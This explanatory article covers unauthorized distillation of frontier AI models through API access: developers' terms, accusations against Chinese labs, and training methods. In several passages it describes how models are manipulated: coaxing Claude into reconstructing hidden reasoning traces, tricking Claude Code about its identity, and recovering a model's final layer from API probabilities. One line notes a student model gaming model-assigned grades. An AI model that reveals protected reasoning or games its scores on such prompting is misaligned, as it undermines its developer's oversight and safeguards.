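# Unauthorized distillation of frontier AI models through API access

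## What developers sell through an API and what their terms forbid

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges (requests and their answers) with its Claude models. Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report of November 2026. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several. If the official is right, Chinese companies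 can get around part of the American limits on advanced chips by buying answers from American models.

### Weights, tokens and training

A language model consists of a small program and a very large set of numbers, called weights. The program turns incoming text into numbers, combines them with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. The values of the weights separate a capable model from a useless one of the same design. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 72 billion weights. At the usual two bytes each, they take up about 144 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive.

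Models process text as tokens, such as short words, fragments of longer words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a likely one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process, several hundred times for a page of text.

A model's weights start out random, and training adjusts them in two main stages. The first, pretraining, uses an enormous collection of text, including web pages, books and computer code. The model predicts each next token, and the training program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the right token more probable. The goal is to lower the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a value of 0.69, and one hundredth gives 4.6. Over trillions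 of tokens, the model picks up grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning, because all of these help it predict the next token. The resulting model continues text well but makes a poor assistant, because it may follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper would.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into a product. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers, typically using the same measure of error as in pretraining but on a much smaller and better dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as solving mathematics problems with known solutions or writing programs that must pass a test, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers also use post-training to build in some of their safeguards, which are the training and filters that make a model refuse or block dangerous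 requests.

Supervised fine-tuning needs good answers, and reinforcement learning needs good tasks and dependable scores. Experts can write this material, but slowly and at high cost. A stronger model can write it faster. Training on a stronger model's output is called distillation, with the stronger model as the teacher and the model in training as the student. Reuters found an example in its review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described how they selected about 5,000 answers from the teacher, OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 bilingual examples, and further trained the student, Qwen2.5-72B, on them.

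Distillation is a legitimate method in itself. Developers of frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for their customers, as Anthropic points out in the same post that makes the accusations. Distillation becomes unauthorized when the teacher's developer has forbidden it, usually in its terms of use.

### What the customer receives

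Developers sell access to their models in two main ways. A subscription lets a person use a model through a website or an app, usually for a monthly fee and within usage limits. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive the answers, usually at a price per token. The API suits anyone who wants answers in bulk, because a script can send requests all day unattended.

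In both cases, the model runs on machines that the developer or its cloud partner controls, and the customer never receives the weights. The developer can therefore monitor traffic, filter requests, raise the price or retire the model. Anthropic reserves the right in its *Usage Policy* to warn, slow down, suspend or cut off a user it suspects of a violation.

Those restrictions do not apply to someone who holds the model's weights. With enough computing power, the holder can run the model as much as they like without being monitored, copy it, and train it to do new things or things it used to refuse. The weights do not include filters that the developer runs as separate software on its own servers, and the developer cannot take the model back. Some companies accept this and release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, as Alibaba did with Qwen2.5-72B. OpenAI, Anthropic and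 Google keep the weights of their leading models private. They would lose control of those models in the same way through weight theft, in which someone copies the weights without permission, by intrusion or through an insider.

API customers may not receive everything the model writes. Many recent models produce a reasoning trace, the step-by-step work before the final answer, and developers often hide it or provide only a summary. Traces are useful for training because they show the student model how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot, late in its campaign, tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces.

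The customer keeps the text of the model's answers and can reuse it indefinitely. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this appeals to Chinese teams because they can make one expensive query to an American model, on a hard question, and train on the answer as often as they like. Closing the account afterwards does not remove answers the customer has already saved. Customers can start distilling a model without breaking into the developer's systems, though The Straits Times notes that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities.

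### The clauses on training rival models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers from using what they buy to build rival models. The wording varies by company, and Anthropic's also varies between its own documents.

OpenAI sets the rules for API and business customers in its Services Agreement. Under the May 2025 edition, a customer may not "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". The agreement defines dozens of terms but not "compete". It makes two exceptions to the ban. A customer may train models that mainly classify or organize data, provided it does not distribute or sell them to others. It may also use outputs to fine-tune the models that OpenAI offers for that purpose. The second exception permits distillation into OpenAI's own models, which the customer continues to pay OpenAI to use. A separate clause bans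 reverse engineering, which OpenAI defines to include "model extraction or stealing attacks".

OpenAI replaced that edition on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. The ban seems to remain in force, since Reuters still described it, including its exceptions, in November 2026. Individual ChatGPT users are covered by OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which contain a shorter ban ("Use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI") and list no exceptions to it. They also forbid users from extracting output automatically, which would rule out most bulk collection even for a harmless purpose.

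Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the contract for API customers, prohibit access "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic has expressly approved it. Customers also may not help a third party do so. Read literally, the clause goes well beyond distillation and would cover a company that used Claude only to write the software around a rival assistant. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) impose a similar ban on subscribers.

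The commercial terms also require customers to follow Anthropic's Usage Policy, which is stricter. Users may not "use outputs to train an AI model" without prior authorization, whether or not the new model is a competitor. Anthropic gives "model distillation" as an example.

Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* is more permissive. It allows customers to train tools that do not compete with Anthropic's own models, such as those for sentiment analysis, summarization, semantic search and anomaly detection, but not general-purpose chatbots or models for open-ended writing. Yet the same page begins by prohibiting any model training without written permission, and its list of forbidden uses includes "Using Outputs as training targets for models", which is what a customer does when training a summarizer on Claude's summaries. Because the permission and the prohibition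 conflict, a careful customer would ask Anthropic first.

Anthropic says it is worried because a model trained on Claude's answers lacks Claude's safety measures, and Anthropic cannot see how anyone uses it. The company also objects to customers using its infrastructure and investment to build direct competitors.

Google states the restriction most plainly. Its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, as of April 2025, prohibit customers from using the services "to develop models that compete with the Services", and the clause itself contains no exception. The terms also prohibit attempts to extract or replicate the underlying models, giving "parameter weights" as an example. ConductAtlas' 2026 summary, *Gemini API Terms of Service*, still lists both prohibitions.

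These bans are slightly at odds with the ownership clauses, in which OpenAI and Anthropic assign to the customer whatever rights they have in the outputs. Anthropic makes the assignment subject to the customer's compliance with the terms, while OpenAI's assignment clause includes no such condition. The customer therefore owns the text but has promised not to use it in one particular way, and a court may or may not enforce that promise. The API contracts also restrict the developers. Anthropic may not train on its commercial customers' content, and OpenAI promises not to use such content to improve its services unless the customer explicitly agrees.

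### Where the developers refuse service

All three companies also limit where customers may use their models. Anthropic is the most explicit about China. It says that, for national security reasons, it does not offer commercial access to Claude there or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. A Shenzhen company therefore may not sign up through an office in Singapore. Anthropic's commercial terms make its policy on supported regions part of the contract.

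OpenAI and Google restrict where customers can use their services, but neither company's clause names a country. OpenAI's customers may not use its services, or offer access to them, outside the "Supported Countries and Territories", and OpenAI can suspend those who do. Google permits access only "within an available region". OpenAI keeps its list of supported countries and territories on a separate page, which it can change without amending the contract.

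Chinese researchers have still used American models, and some have said so publicly. In addition to the Shanghai project, an April 2025 paper from Alibaba describes how the company's researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o write non-Chinese training examples. The researchers then refined and scored the answers and trained smaller Qwen models on them. Reuters did not report how they got access to the OpenAI models.

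The contracts also restrict resale, which is an obvious way around a regional limit. OpenAI's business customers may not resell or lease access to their accounts, or buy or sell API keys (the codes that identify a paying customer's software). Anthropic forbids users to resell Claude or relay requests to it through unauthorized means, including services that pass requests through consumer subscriptions. According to Anthropic, the three companies it accuses relied on commercial resellers of this kind. A Chinese laboratory breaks the regional rule just by being a customer, and it also breaks the training rule if it trains a rival model on Claude's answers without permission, which is the only one of the two rules an American company would break by doing the same.

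## Which kinds of copying count as unauthorized distillation

Copying counts as unauthorized distillation when someone trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model and that developer has forbidden this use. Distillation that the developer's terms allow does not count. A Chinese firm that has Claude translate contracts through a transfer station (a reseller that conceals who sends the requests) breaks Anthropic's regional rule, but it is not distilling Claude because it does not train a model on the translations. Unauthorized distillation often involves large volumes of requests and false names, but the definition requires neither.

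The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, uses looser vocabulary. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) contrasts "authorized" distillation, done inside one company or under a permissive licence, with "adversarial" distillation, which "often" involves covert access and "often" breaks the developer's terms. Under that wording, distillation could count as adversarial without breaking any rule. The Forum also concedes that people use every method on its list for harmless purposes, so the method alone does not show whether a given case is legitimate.

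In recent months, Chinese developers have asked Beijing's industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organized collection for training begins, according to a person cited by The Straits Times.

### Taking the weights or calculating them

Weight theft gives the thief the original model, while distillation produces a different model that imitates the teacher in the areas its training covered. The new model has its own weights and often a different size and design. The distiller has no access to the teacher's internals, which is one reason *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) rejects the phrase "model theft".

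Researchers have also worked out some of a model's actual weights from its answers. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did this to commercial models for the first time. Their method exploits the last step of the computation. By then the model has condensed the text so far into a list of *h* numbers, and it multiplies them by a table of weights, **W**, to get one score for each of the *l* tokens in its vocabulary:

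scores = **W** · *g*(*p*)

Here *p* is the prompt and *g*(*p*) is the list of *h* numbers. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, *h* is 4,096 and *l* is 32,000, so every list of 32,000 scores is a combination of the same 4,096 columns of **W**. If someone collects score lists for random prompts, each new list after the first *h* or so is a combination of earlier ones. A standard matrix calculation finds where this happens, which reveals *h*. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model, the number of independent directions rose with each query and stopped at 2,048, the model's true width. The same calculation also recovers **W**, but multiplied by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix.

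No commercial API that the team knew of returned complete score lists. Some returned the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. The team combined these two features to reconstruct the full lists. For less than $20, they recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage. For gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered only the width and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI had approved the work, and the team deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the method harder or more expensive.

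The last layer is a small part of a model, holding about 131 million of the roughly 7 billion weights in LLaMA 7B, or 2%. Carlini and colleagues explain that older techniques for recovering entire networks do not scale to commercial language models. Later in 2024, *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* still listed only isolated components as recovered, such as the last layer and the procedure for picking tokens. OpenAI and Google forbid this kind of recovery, but it is not distillation because it does not involve training another model on the answers.

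### Grading a student and writing its software

Sokhansanj and the Frontier Model Forum both count grading as a form of distillation. For example, a laboratory's own model might write ten answers to each problem, with GPT-5 only marking them. The marks serve as the scores in reinforcement learning, so GPT-5's outputs train the laboratory's model even though the training data contains no sentences written by GPT-5. The Forum is most concerned about requests that the grader explain its marking in full, because the explanation exposes the grader's reasoning as well as its marks.

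Whether the developer has forbidden grading depends on the wording of its terms. The ban in Anthropic's Usage Policy covers grades, but the phrase "training targets" on its help page fits them less well, because the student model does not learn to reproduce them. If the laboratory uses GPT-5 only to compare finished models, no training takes place and the definition does not apply. OpenAI and Google might still object, because they forbid customers to use outputs to *develop* competing models, and testing is part of development.

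Programming help raises a similar problem. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write, analyse and refine its internal software, and that it tried to trick the tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

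The code is an output of Claude, but a program that Claude writes to manage a training run does not itself train the model. On this charge alone, MiniMax would have broken Anthropic's ban on building competing products without distilling anything. A company would be distilling if it saved its engineers' Claude sessions and trained a model on them, which is easy to do because the sessions are worked examples of professional programming. The agencies separately accuse MiniMax of distilling software engineering skills from Claude Code, and that charge fits the definition.

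### Answers that arrive second-hand

Many web pages now contain pasted chatbot answers. A developer who collects such pages in bulk for pretraining trains on rivals' outputs, usually without knowing which pages contain them. It is unclear whether this breaks any prohibition, because the person who posted the answer accepted the chatbot's terms but trained nothing, while the developer who collected the page may have accepted no terms at all. Public disclosures rarely show whether a model was trained this way. The American company Thinking Machines' *Training Data Documentation* lists content from the open internet, datasets from third parties and synthetic data, which is too general to show whether rivals' answers are included. Calling every such model an unauthorized copy would apply the term to most of the industry, so it is better reserved for models whose developers sought out a rival's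 answers.

Buying conversation logs is much closer to deliberate collection. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), citing Bloomberg's reporting, describes foreign developers buying records of conversations from third-party services that run on Western models. The conversations came from legitimate customers who had their own reasons for asking, so blocking suspicious accounts would not stop the trade. The article names no buyer or seller and gives no volumes.

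If the report is right, the buyers train on a rival's outputs. Whether that is prohibited depends on the contract. A service that knowingly sells Claude logs to a rival's training team breaks Anthropic's rule against helping third parties, and the resulting model counts as unauthorized distillation even if the buyer never signed anything. The ban in OpenAI's May 2025 business contract covers what the customer does with the output, and it is less clear that selling logs to someone else's training team breaches it. Logs are probably less efficient training material than answers to questions the buyer chose, because they contain only what users happened to ask about.

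A company can get the same answers from an academic dataset without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose a researcher has GPT answer thousands of questions, studies the results and publishes them. Two years later, a company downloads the file and trains a chatbot on it. The researcher did not build a competitor, and the company did not collect the answers. If the company is also an OpenAI customer, the question is whether its promise covers answers that OpenAI's model gave to somebody else. If it is not a customer, the prohibition probably does not apply to it. Researchers who build open models used to worry that developers would cut off their API access over such datasets. But Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the American research institute Ai2, recalls only one prominent case of restricted corporate accounts before the recent action against Chinese companies (*The distillation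 panic*, in his newsletter Interconnects).

Lambert adds a harder case. A developer uses GPT to write examples, then trains a small model on them to turn PDF files into clean text. The small model converts many documents, and the developer trains a large new model on the result. The small model is distilled from GPT, but calling the large one a copy of GPT would be misleading, because GPT wrote none of the converted text and people wrote most of it. The distinction is less clear when the intermediate model writes its own answers, because a company could train on a rival's model indirectly in this way just to avoid the label. The intermediate model would still count as unauthorized distillation if the rival had forbidden the training.

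### Open-weight teachers and American students

An open-weight model's licence sets what people may do with it after downloading it. Thinking Machines, the company of former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, released its first large model, Inkling, in July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company had used data from open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training, while Tom's Hardware relayed a claim about "early training data". Both descriptions fit the company's own account that it began post-training, the last main stage, with supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data from "open-weights models including Kimi K2.5". This took a small fraction of the computing power, and most of the rest went into reinforcement learning.

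An American company trained its model, Inkling, on outputs from Kimi K2.5, a model made by its Chinese rival Moonshot AI. The European Open Source AI Index lists Kimi K2.5 under a Modified MIT licence, which Moonshot introduced with the earlier Kimi K2. The *Modified MIT License* (2025) for K2 lets anyone use, modify and sell the software "without restriction". Its one added condition is that a product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K2". The licence does not forbid training on the model's outputs. Unless K2.5's version adds such a ban, training Inkling on its outputs was permitted distillation.

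That conclusion may not hold if Thinking Machines bought K2.5's answers through an API, where other terms could apply. The company has not said whether it did so or ran the model itself, and it has not named the other open models it used. Licences also change between versions. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a different licence.

The NSA, CISA and FBI list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot allegedly distilled, but distilling that model may have been permitted. OpenAI released its weights under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that does not ban training on a model's answers. Moonshot could have run the model on its own machines without an OpenAI account. If it did, it broke no prohibition by training on the outputs, just as Thinking Machines broke none by training on Moonshot's. The entry does not weaken the charges about closed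 models such as Claude and GPT-5, but it shows that the agencies did not separate permitted distillation from unauthorized distillation in their list.

Building directly on someone else's weights is also different from distillation. Cursor, an American maker of programming software, made its Composer 2 model by training Kimi K2.5 further, so it had no need to imitate Kimi's answers. Moonshot publicly welcomed this and described Cursor's access as part of "an authorized commercial partnership", in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced.

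American developers have also acknowledged training on closed models. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk replied that AI companies generally distill one another. When the lawyer pressed him for a yes, he said "Partly", according to Interconnects, which quotes the exchange. Because xAI's Grok competes directly with ChatGPT, this was unauthorized distillation if xAI collected the answers as an ordinary customer, but Musk did not say in the quoted exchange what xAI collected or how.

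Lambert admits that Ai2's Olmo models are distilled from "a mix of open and closed models". He does not name the closed ones, and it is debatable whether a model that a research institute gives away "competes" with OpenAI's products. The same doubt applies to a February 2026 paper described by The Straits Times. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for teams of programming agents, then used the plans to help train a small model to organize such work. This model hardly competes with ChatGPT, though it might replace a few paid requests to OpenAI.

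### Distillation, extraction and attack

The word "distillation" means only that a student model learns from a teacher model, and doesn't imply that anyone did wrong. Nathan Lambert's Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* cites a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean for the original technical sense, in which the student learned to match the teacher's whole probability distribution over possible outputs. Today the student usually learns from finished text, and Lambert thinks "synthetic data", which also doesn't imply wrongdoing, would be a better name for this practice.

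"Extraction" implies that something inside the model has come out. That is literally true of the weights Carlini extracted and of a hidden reasoning trace that a customer coaxes a model into revealing. The word is less apt when Anthropic writes of "capabilities extracted from American models", because the teacher loses no ability and how much the student gains has to be measured rather than assumed.

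Lambert objects to Anthropic's term "distillation attacks" because it casts suspicion of crime on a technique that academics and small companies rely on. He would call the Chinese companies' conduct "jailbreaking or abuse", after the methods they used to get the answers. Those labels fit fake accounts and tricks for exposing hidden reasoning, but they don't cover a customer who signs up under its own name, asks ordinary questions and trains a rival model on the answers in breach of the terms of service. Security researchers use "attack" for any technique that defeats a protection, whether or not the owner objects. Carlini's team had OpenAI's approval before extracting weights from its models, and still called the work an attack.

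## How a model is trained on another model's answers

The original form of distillation needs the teacher's probabilities, which commercial APIs usually do not provide. A distiller who gets only text has to train on that text or find another way to learn from the teacher.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to fit what a large, slow network had learned into a small, fast one. They worked on image and speech recognition, but the method carries over to language models, which pick the next token much as an image classifier picks a label. The network computes a score *z* for each option, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

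*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities, so the unlikely options have more influence on training. The student computes its own probabilities, *q*, at the same temperature, and training reduces the mismatch between the two sets:

soft loss = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ

If the correct answer is known, the full loss also includes the ordinary error on that answer:

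loss = *a* · *T*² · (soft loss) + (1 − *a*) · (−ln *q*correct, at *T* = 1)

Hinton and his co-authors usually got the best results with a much lower weight on the second term. The soft loss is multiplied by *T*² because raising the temperature shrinks its gradients by roughly that factor.

Suppose a vocabulary has only three words and the prompt is "The capital of Australia is".

| Next word | Teacher's score | Teacher, *T* = 1 | Teacher, *T* = 2 | Student's score | Student, *T* = 2 |
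|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 4 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 2 | 0.506 |
| Sydney | 2 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0 | 0.186 |
| Paris | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 1 | 0.307 |

At *T* = 2 the soft loss is 0.97, and it would fall to 0.83 if the student matched the teacher exactly. Training therefore raises the student's scores for Canberra and Sydney and lowers its score for Paris. The teacher's probabilities show that Sydney is a far more reasonable mistake than Paris, and the student learns this from a single example.

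The extra information helped a great deal in an early test on handwritten digits. A small network made 146 errors when trained normally and 74 when trained to match a large network, which itself made 67. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's examples. After they corrected one setting that made the student answer "3" too rarely, it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. The student could still learn what a 3 looks like because the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits indicated how much each one resembled a 3.

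### Training on text alone

To compute the soft loss for a language model, the distiller needs the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the text. An API that returns only text gives just the chosen token at each position. In 2024, Carlini's method could rebuild the full lists of probabilities from some APIs, but OpenAI and Google have since made this harder. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that even when the distiller has the probabilities, the two models may divide text into different tokens, which makes their probabilities difficult to match.

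Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, worked out what can replace the soft loss. Ideally the student would match the teacher's probabilities for whole texts, but the number of possible texts is far too large to add up. They kept only one, *y*, the most probable text that a search of the teacher's outputs could find. For a prompt *x*, the loss becomes:

loss = −ln *P*student(*y* | *x*) = −Σⱼ ln *P*student(*y*ⱼ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ⱼ₋₁)

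The student's error is its negative log-likelihood of the teacher's text. Fine-tuning usually uses this measure, so a distiller needs only ordinary software and a file of questions and answers.

Suppose the teacher in the example writes "Canberra". At *T* = 1 the student gives that word a probability of 0.67, so the loss is 0.41. Training on this answer raises the student's probability for "Canberra" and lowers it for "Sydney" and "Paris", although the teacher gives "Sydney" a higher probability than the student does. If the distiller asked the same question 100 times, the teacher would write "Sydney" about 12 times and "Paris" once or twice, and the average effect of training on those answers would be close to that of matching the teacher's probabilities directly. However, the distiller would have to pay for 100 answers to get the information contained in one list of probabilities.

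In Kim and Rush's translation tests, the loss of information did less harm than this suggests. The single text accounted for only about 1% to 2% of the teacher's total probability, but students trained on such texts beat students trained on word-by-word probabilities in English-to-German translation and roughly equalled them in Thai-to-English.

### What a distiller can collect

Plain question-and-answer pairs are the simplest training material. The student learns the content of the answers along with their format and tone. This works well for tasks like translation and summarizing, where the answer contains everything worth learning, but badly for hard problems with short answers. DeepSeek's training data for its reasoning model R1, which the company describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), includes a competition problem whose answer is 12. A student trained on "12" alone has almost nothing to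 imitate and may memorize it.

A reasoning trace for the same problem runs to more than a page. The model tries a geometric approach, switches to calculus, rechecks its steps because a result looks too simple, and finally factorizes 289. Every token in the trace is a training target, so the student is trained on each step. For mathematics, programming and science, a trace is therefore much more useful than an answer alone. It adds little for easy questions, and DeepSeek included no trace for queries such as "hello".

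If the developer hides the trace, a distiller may have to ask for the reasoning in another way. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek gave Claude a completed response and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it. This reconstruction may not match the steps that produced the response, but it can still be good training material if its steps are valid and lead to the right answer.

In a tool-use or coding session, a model issues a command, such as running a test, reads the result and decides what to do next. A student trained on records of these sessions learns when to use a tool, how to format the command and how to recover when something fails. Such records are hard to find on the web because programmers publish finished code far more often than the failed attempts behind it. Model developers also cannot easily hide the commands when the customer's own software has to run them.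 DeepSeek had a further reason to want these records. It made little use of reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1 because the tasks took so long to score, and it proposed training on filtered attempts as one remedy. Sessions are expensive to collect because each can take dozens of exchanges, and each new request usually repeats the earlier steps. Anthropic said that all three campaigns it reported targeted tool use, coding and the reasoning needed for multi-step work.

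Grades serve as the score in reinforcement learning. In DeepSeek's version, the student writes several attempts at each question, and the training program compares each attempt's score, *r*ᵢ, with the rest of the group:

advantage of attempt *i* = (*r*ᵢ − group average) / (group standard deviation)

If a teacher gives four attempts marks of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first attempt more likely and the last less likely. A mark contains much less information than a written answer, but it applies to the student's own work. Marks from a teacher are most valuable for tasks such as writing, which have no answer key. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a short program can mark the attempts for free.

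Grades from a model also carry a risk, because the student may learn to get high grades without doing the task well. When DeepSeek used its own model to score helpfulness, the scores rose during training while performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek limited such scores to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning. A stronger teacher's grades might be harder to exploit and therefore more useful to a distiller.

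When the teacher supplies new practice tasks instead of answers, the student learns only by attempting them. DeepSeek used about 80,000 questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic for R1's reinforcement learning. Anthropic says distillers want to generate "tens of thousands of unique tasks" from Claude for the same purpose. A good task can be more useful than a good answer because the student can attempt it many times; DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts per question. The score also comes from a test rather than the teacher's solution, so the student can become better than the teacher at that kind of task.

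The student learns nothing from a task if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, because all the advantages are then zero. The tests must also be reliable. DeepSeek collected 7,655 contest problems whose official test cases were not public and used one of its earlier models to write programs that generated new test cases. It discarded tests that known correct solutions failed, then kept those remaining that known wrong solutions failed.

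Distillers can combine these materials. In a February 2026 letter to a US House of Representatives committee, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI wrote that Chinese actors had moved beyond collecting reasoning traces. It described multi-stage processes that included synthetic data, large-scale cleaning and training the student to prefer better answers over worse ones. The quoted passage gives no example, but each part matches a standard step in post-training.

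### DeepSeek's recipe for R1

DeepSeek has published an unusually full account of a distillation that used its own model as the teacher. It made one set of 804,745 examples and trained six open-weight models on it. Four were from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, and they ranged from 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights.

DeepSeek started with a large set of questions, had the teacher answer each reasoning question several times, and kept only the correct answers. It checked many answers with fixed rules and used its V3 model to compare others with a reference solution. It also dropped traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, because they were hard to read.

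This filtering can make the training data more accurate than the teacher. If a teacher solves a problem 60% of the time, four attempts will include at least one correct answer 97% of the time, and only the correct ones go into the student's training data. However, a check on the answer alone will pass a trace that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. Filtering is also much harder to apply to essays or advice. For writing, factual questions and translation, DeepSeek reused part of the data it had prepared for V3.

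The finished set contained 395,285 mathematics examples, 211,129 programming examples, about 20,000 on science and logic, and 177,812 general ones. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens. The teacher for the reasoning examples was an intermediate version of R1, saved after its first round of reinforcement learning, although another appendix to the paper describes the whole set as generated with R1. DeepSeek used the same examples to train both the six students and R1 itself.

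The training was ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Each student went through the examples two or three times, with texts of up to 32,768 tokens. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on the students, though it expected that doing so would help substantially. For comparison, it trained one of the same starting models, with 32 billion weights, by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. The distilled version of that model scored higher on every test reported.

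The set contains about 4.3 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 was pretrained on 14.8 trillion, more than 3,000 times as many. A student model can learn from so little text because it already has knowledge of language, mathematics and code, and the examples mainly show it how to use that knowledge in long answers. Another company could use the same method with someone else's model as the teacher, because only the first step, generating the answers, requires access to the teacher.

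### Learning from the student's own attempts

A known flaw of imitation is that the student is trained only to continue text the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes, as *On-Policy Distillation with Best-of-N Teacher Rollout Selection* (2026) explains. If the teacher never makes a particular algebra mistake, its answers never show how to recover from it. Traces in which the teacher doubts and corrects itself help, but they cover the teacher's mistakes, not the student's.

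In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher responds to it. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives the standard loss. For an attempt of *N* tokens written by the student:

loss = average over attempts of (1/*N*) Σᵢ *D*(teacher's probabilities at position *i*, student's probabilities at position *i*)

*D* measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. Both models compute these probabilities from the question and the text the student has written so far, so the student gets feedback on every token in a situation it actually reaches. However, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation* that the teacher has to guide attempts it would rarely make itself, and that the mismatch can grow because each updated student writes the next round of attempts.

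This loss needs the teacher's probabilities, so it does not work with an API that returns only text. Hong and colleagues, at the National University of Singapore and Tencent, replaced the probabilities with written marking criteria. In one experiment, the teacher was GPT-5.2, reached through its API, and the student was Qwen3-4B, which has about 4 billion weights. For each question, the teacher wrote four answers and the student wrote eight. The teacher then compared the two groups, listed 4 to 12 weighted criteria that a good answer should meet, and marked each of the student's answers against them without being told which model wrote it. The weighted share of criteria that an answer met was its score for reinforcement learning.

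In one example, the student model produced an attempt that contained most of a valid argument and another that made up its derivation and guessed the answer. They scored 0.70 and 0.55 when each was given a single overall mark, but 0.77 and 0.23 when marked against the criteria, which provided a much clearer signal for training.

The team repeated the test with an open-weight teacher, which let it compare methods directly. On four mathematics competitions, marking by criteria closed 74% of the gap between student and teacher, standard on-policy distillation from probabilities closed 42%, and plain imitation closed about 4%. Imitation can probably do better than this, because the training set had only about 17,000 problems and DeepSeek got large gains from imitation with some 800,000 examples. The experiment also covered only one small student and one subject, but it suggests that a developer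 cannot stop effective distillation just by withholding probabilities.

The team found that the probabilities likely did worse because they were a poor guide to which attempts were correct. Given a correct and an incorrect attempt, the criteria scored the correct one higher about 90% of the time. The teacher's probabilities did so only 35% of the time, worse than guessing. Hong and colleagues suggest that a teacher may assign high probability to fluent but faulty reasoning and low probability to correct work in an unfamiliar style.

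In practice, the two approaches differ mainly in when a distiller needs access to the teacher model. Imitation needs only saved answers, but marking the student's attempts requires access throughout training, because the student generates them as it trains.

### What the answers cost

Anthropic attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. It did not publish their length or price, so any estimate must assume both. If an exchange averages 5,000 output tokens, which is close to the average in DeepSeek's R1 data, and the price is $15 per million output tokens, each exchange costs 7.5 cents. At that rate, 13 million exchanges would produce 65 billion tokens and cost $975,000, and 150,000 exchanges would produce 750 million tokens and cost $11,250.

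| Assumptions | 150,000 exchanges | 13 million exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 output tokens at $15 per million | $2,250 | $195,000 |
| 5,000 output tokens at $15 per million | $11,250 | $975,000 |
| 5,000 output tokens at $30 per million | $22,500 | $1.95 million |
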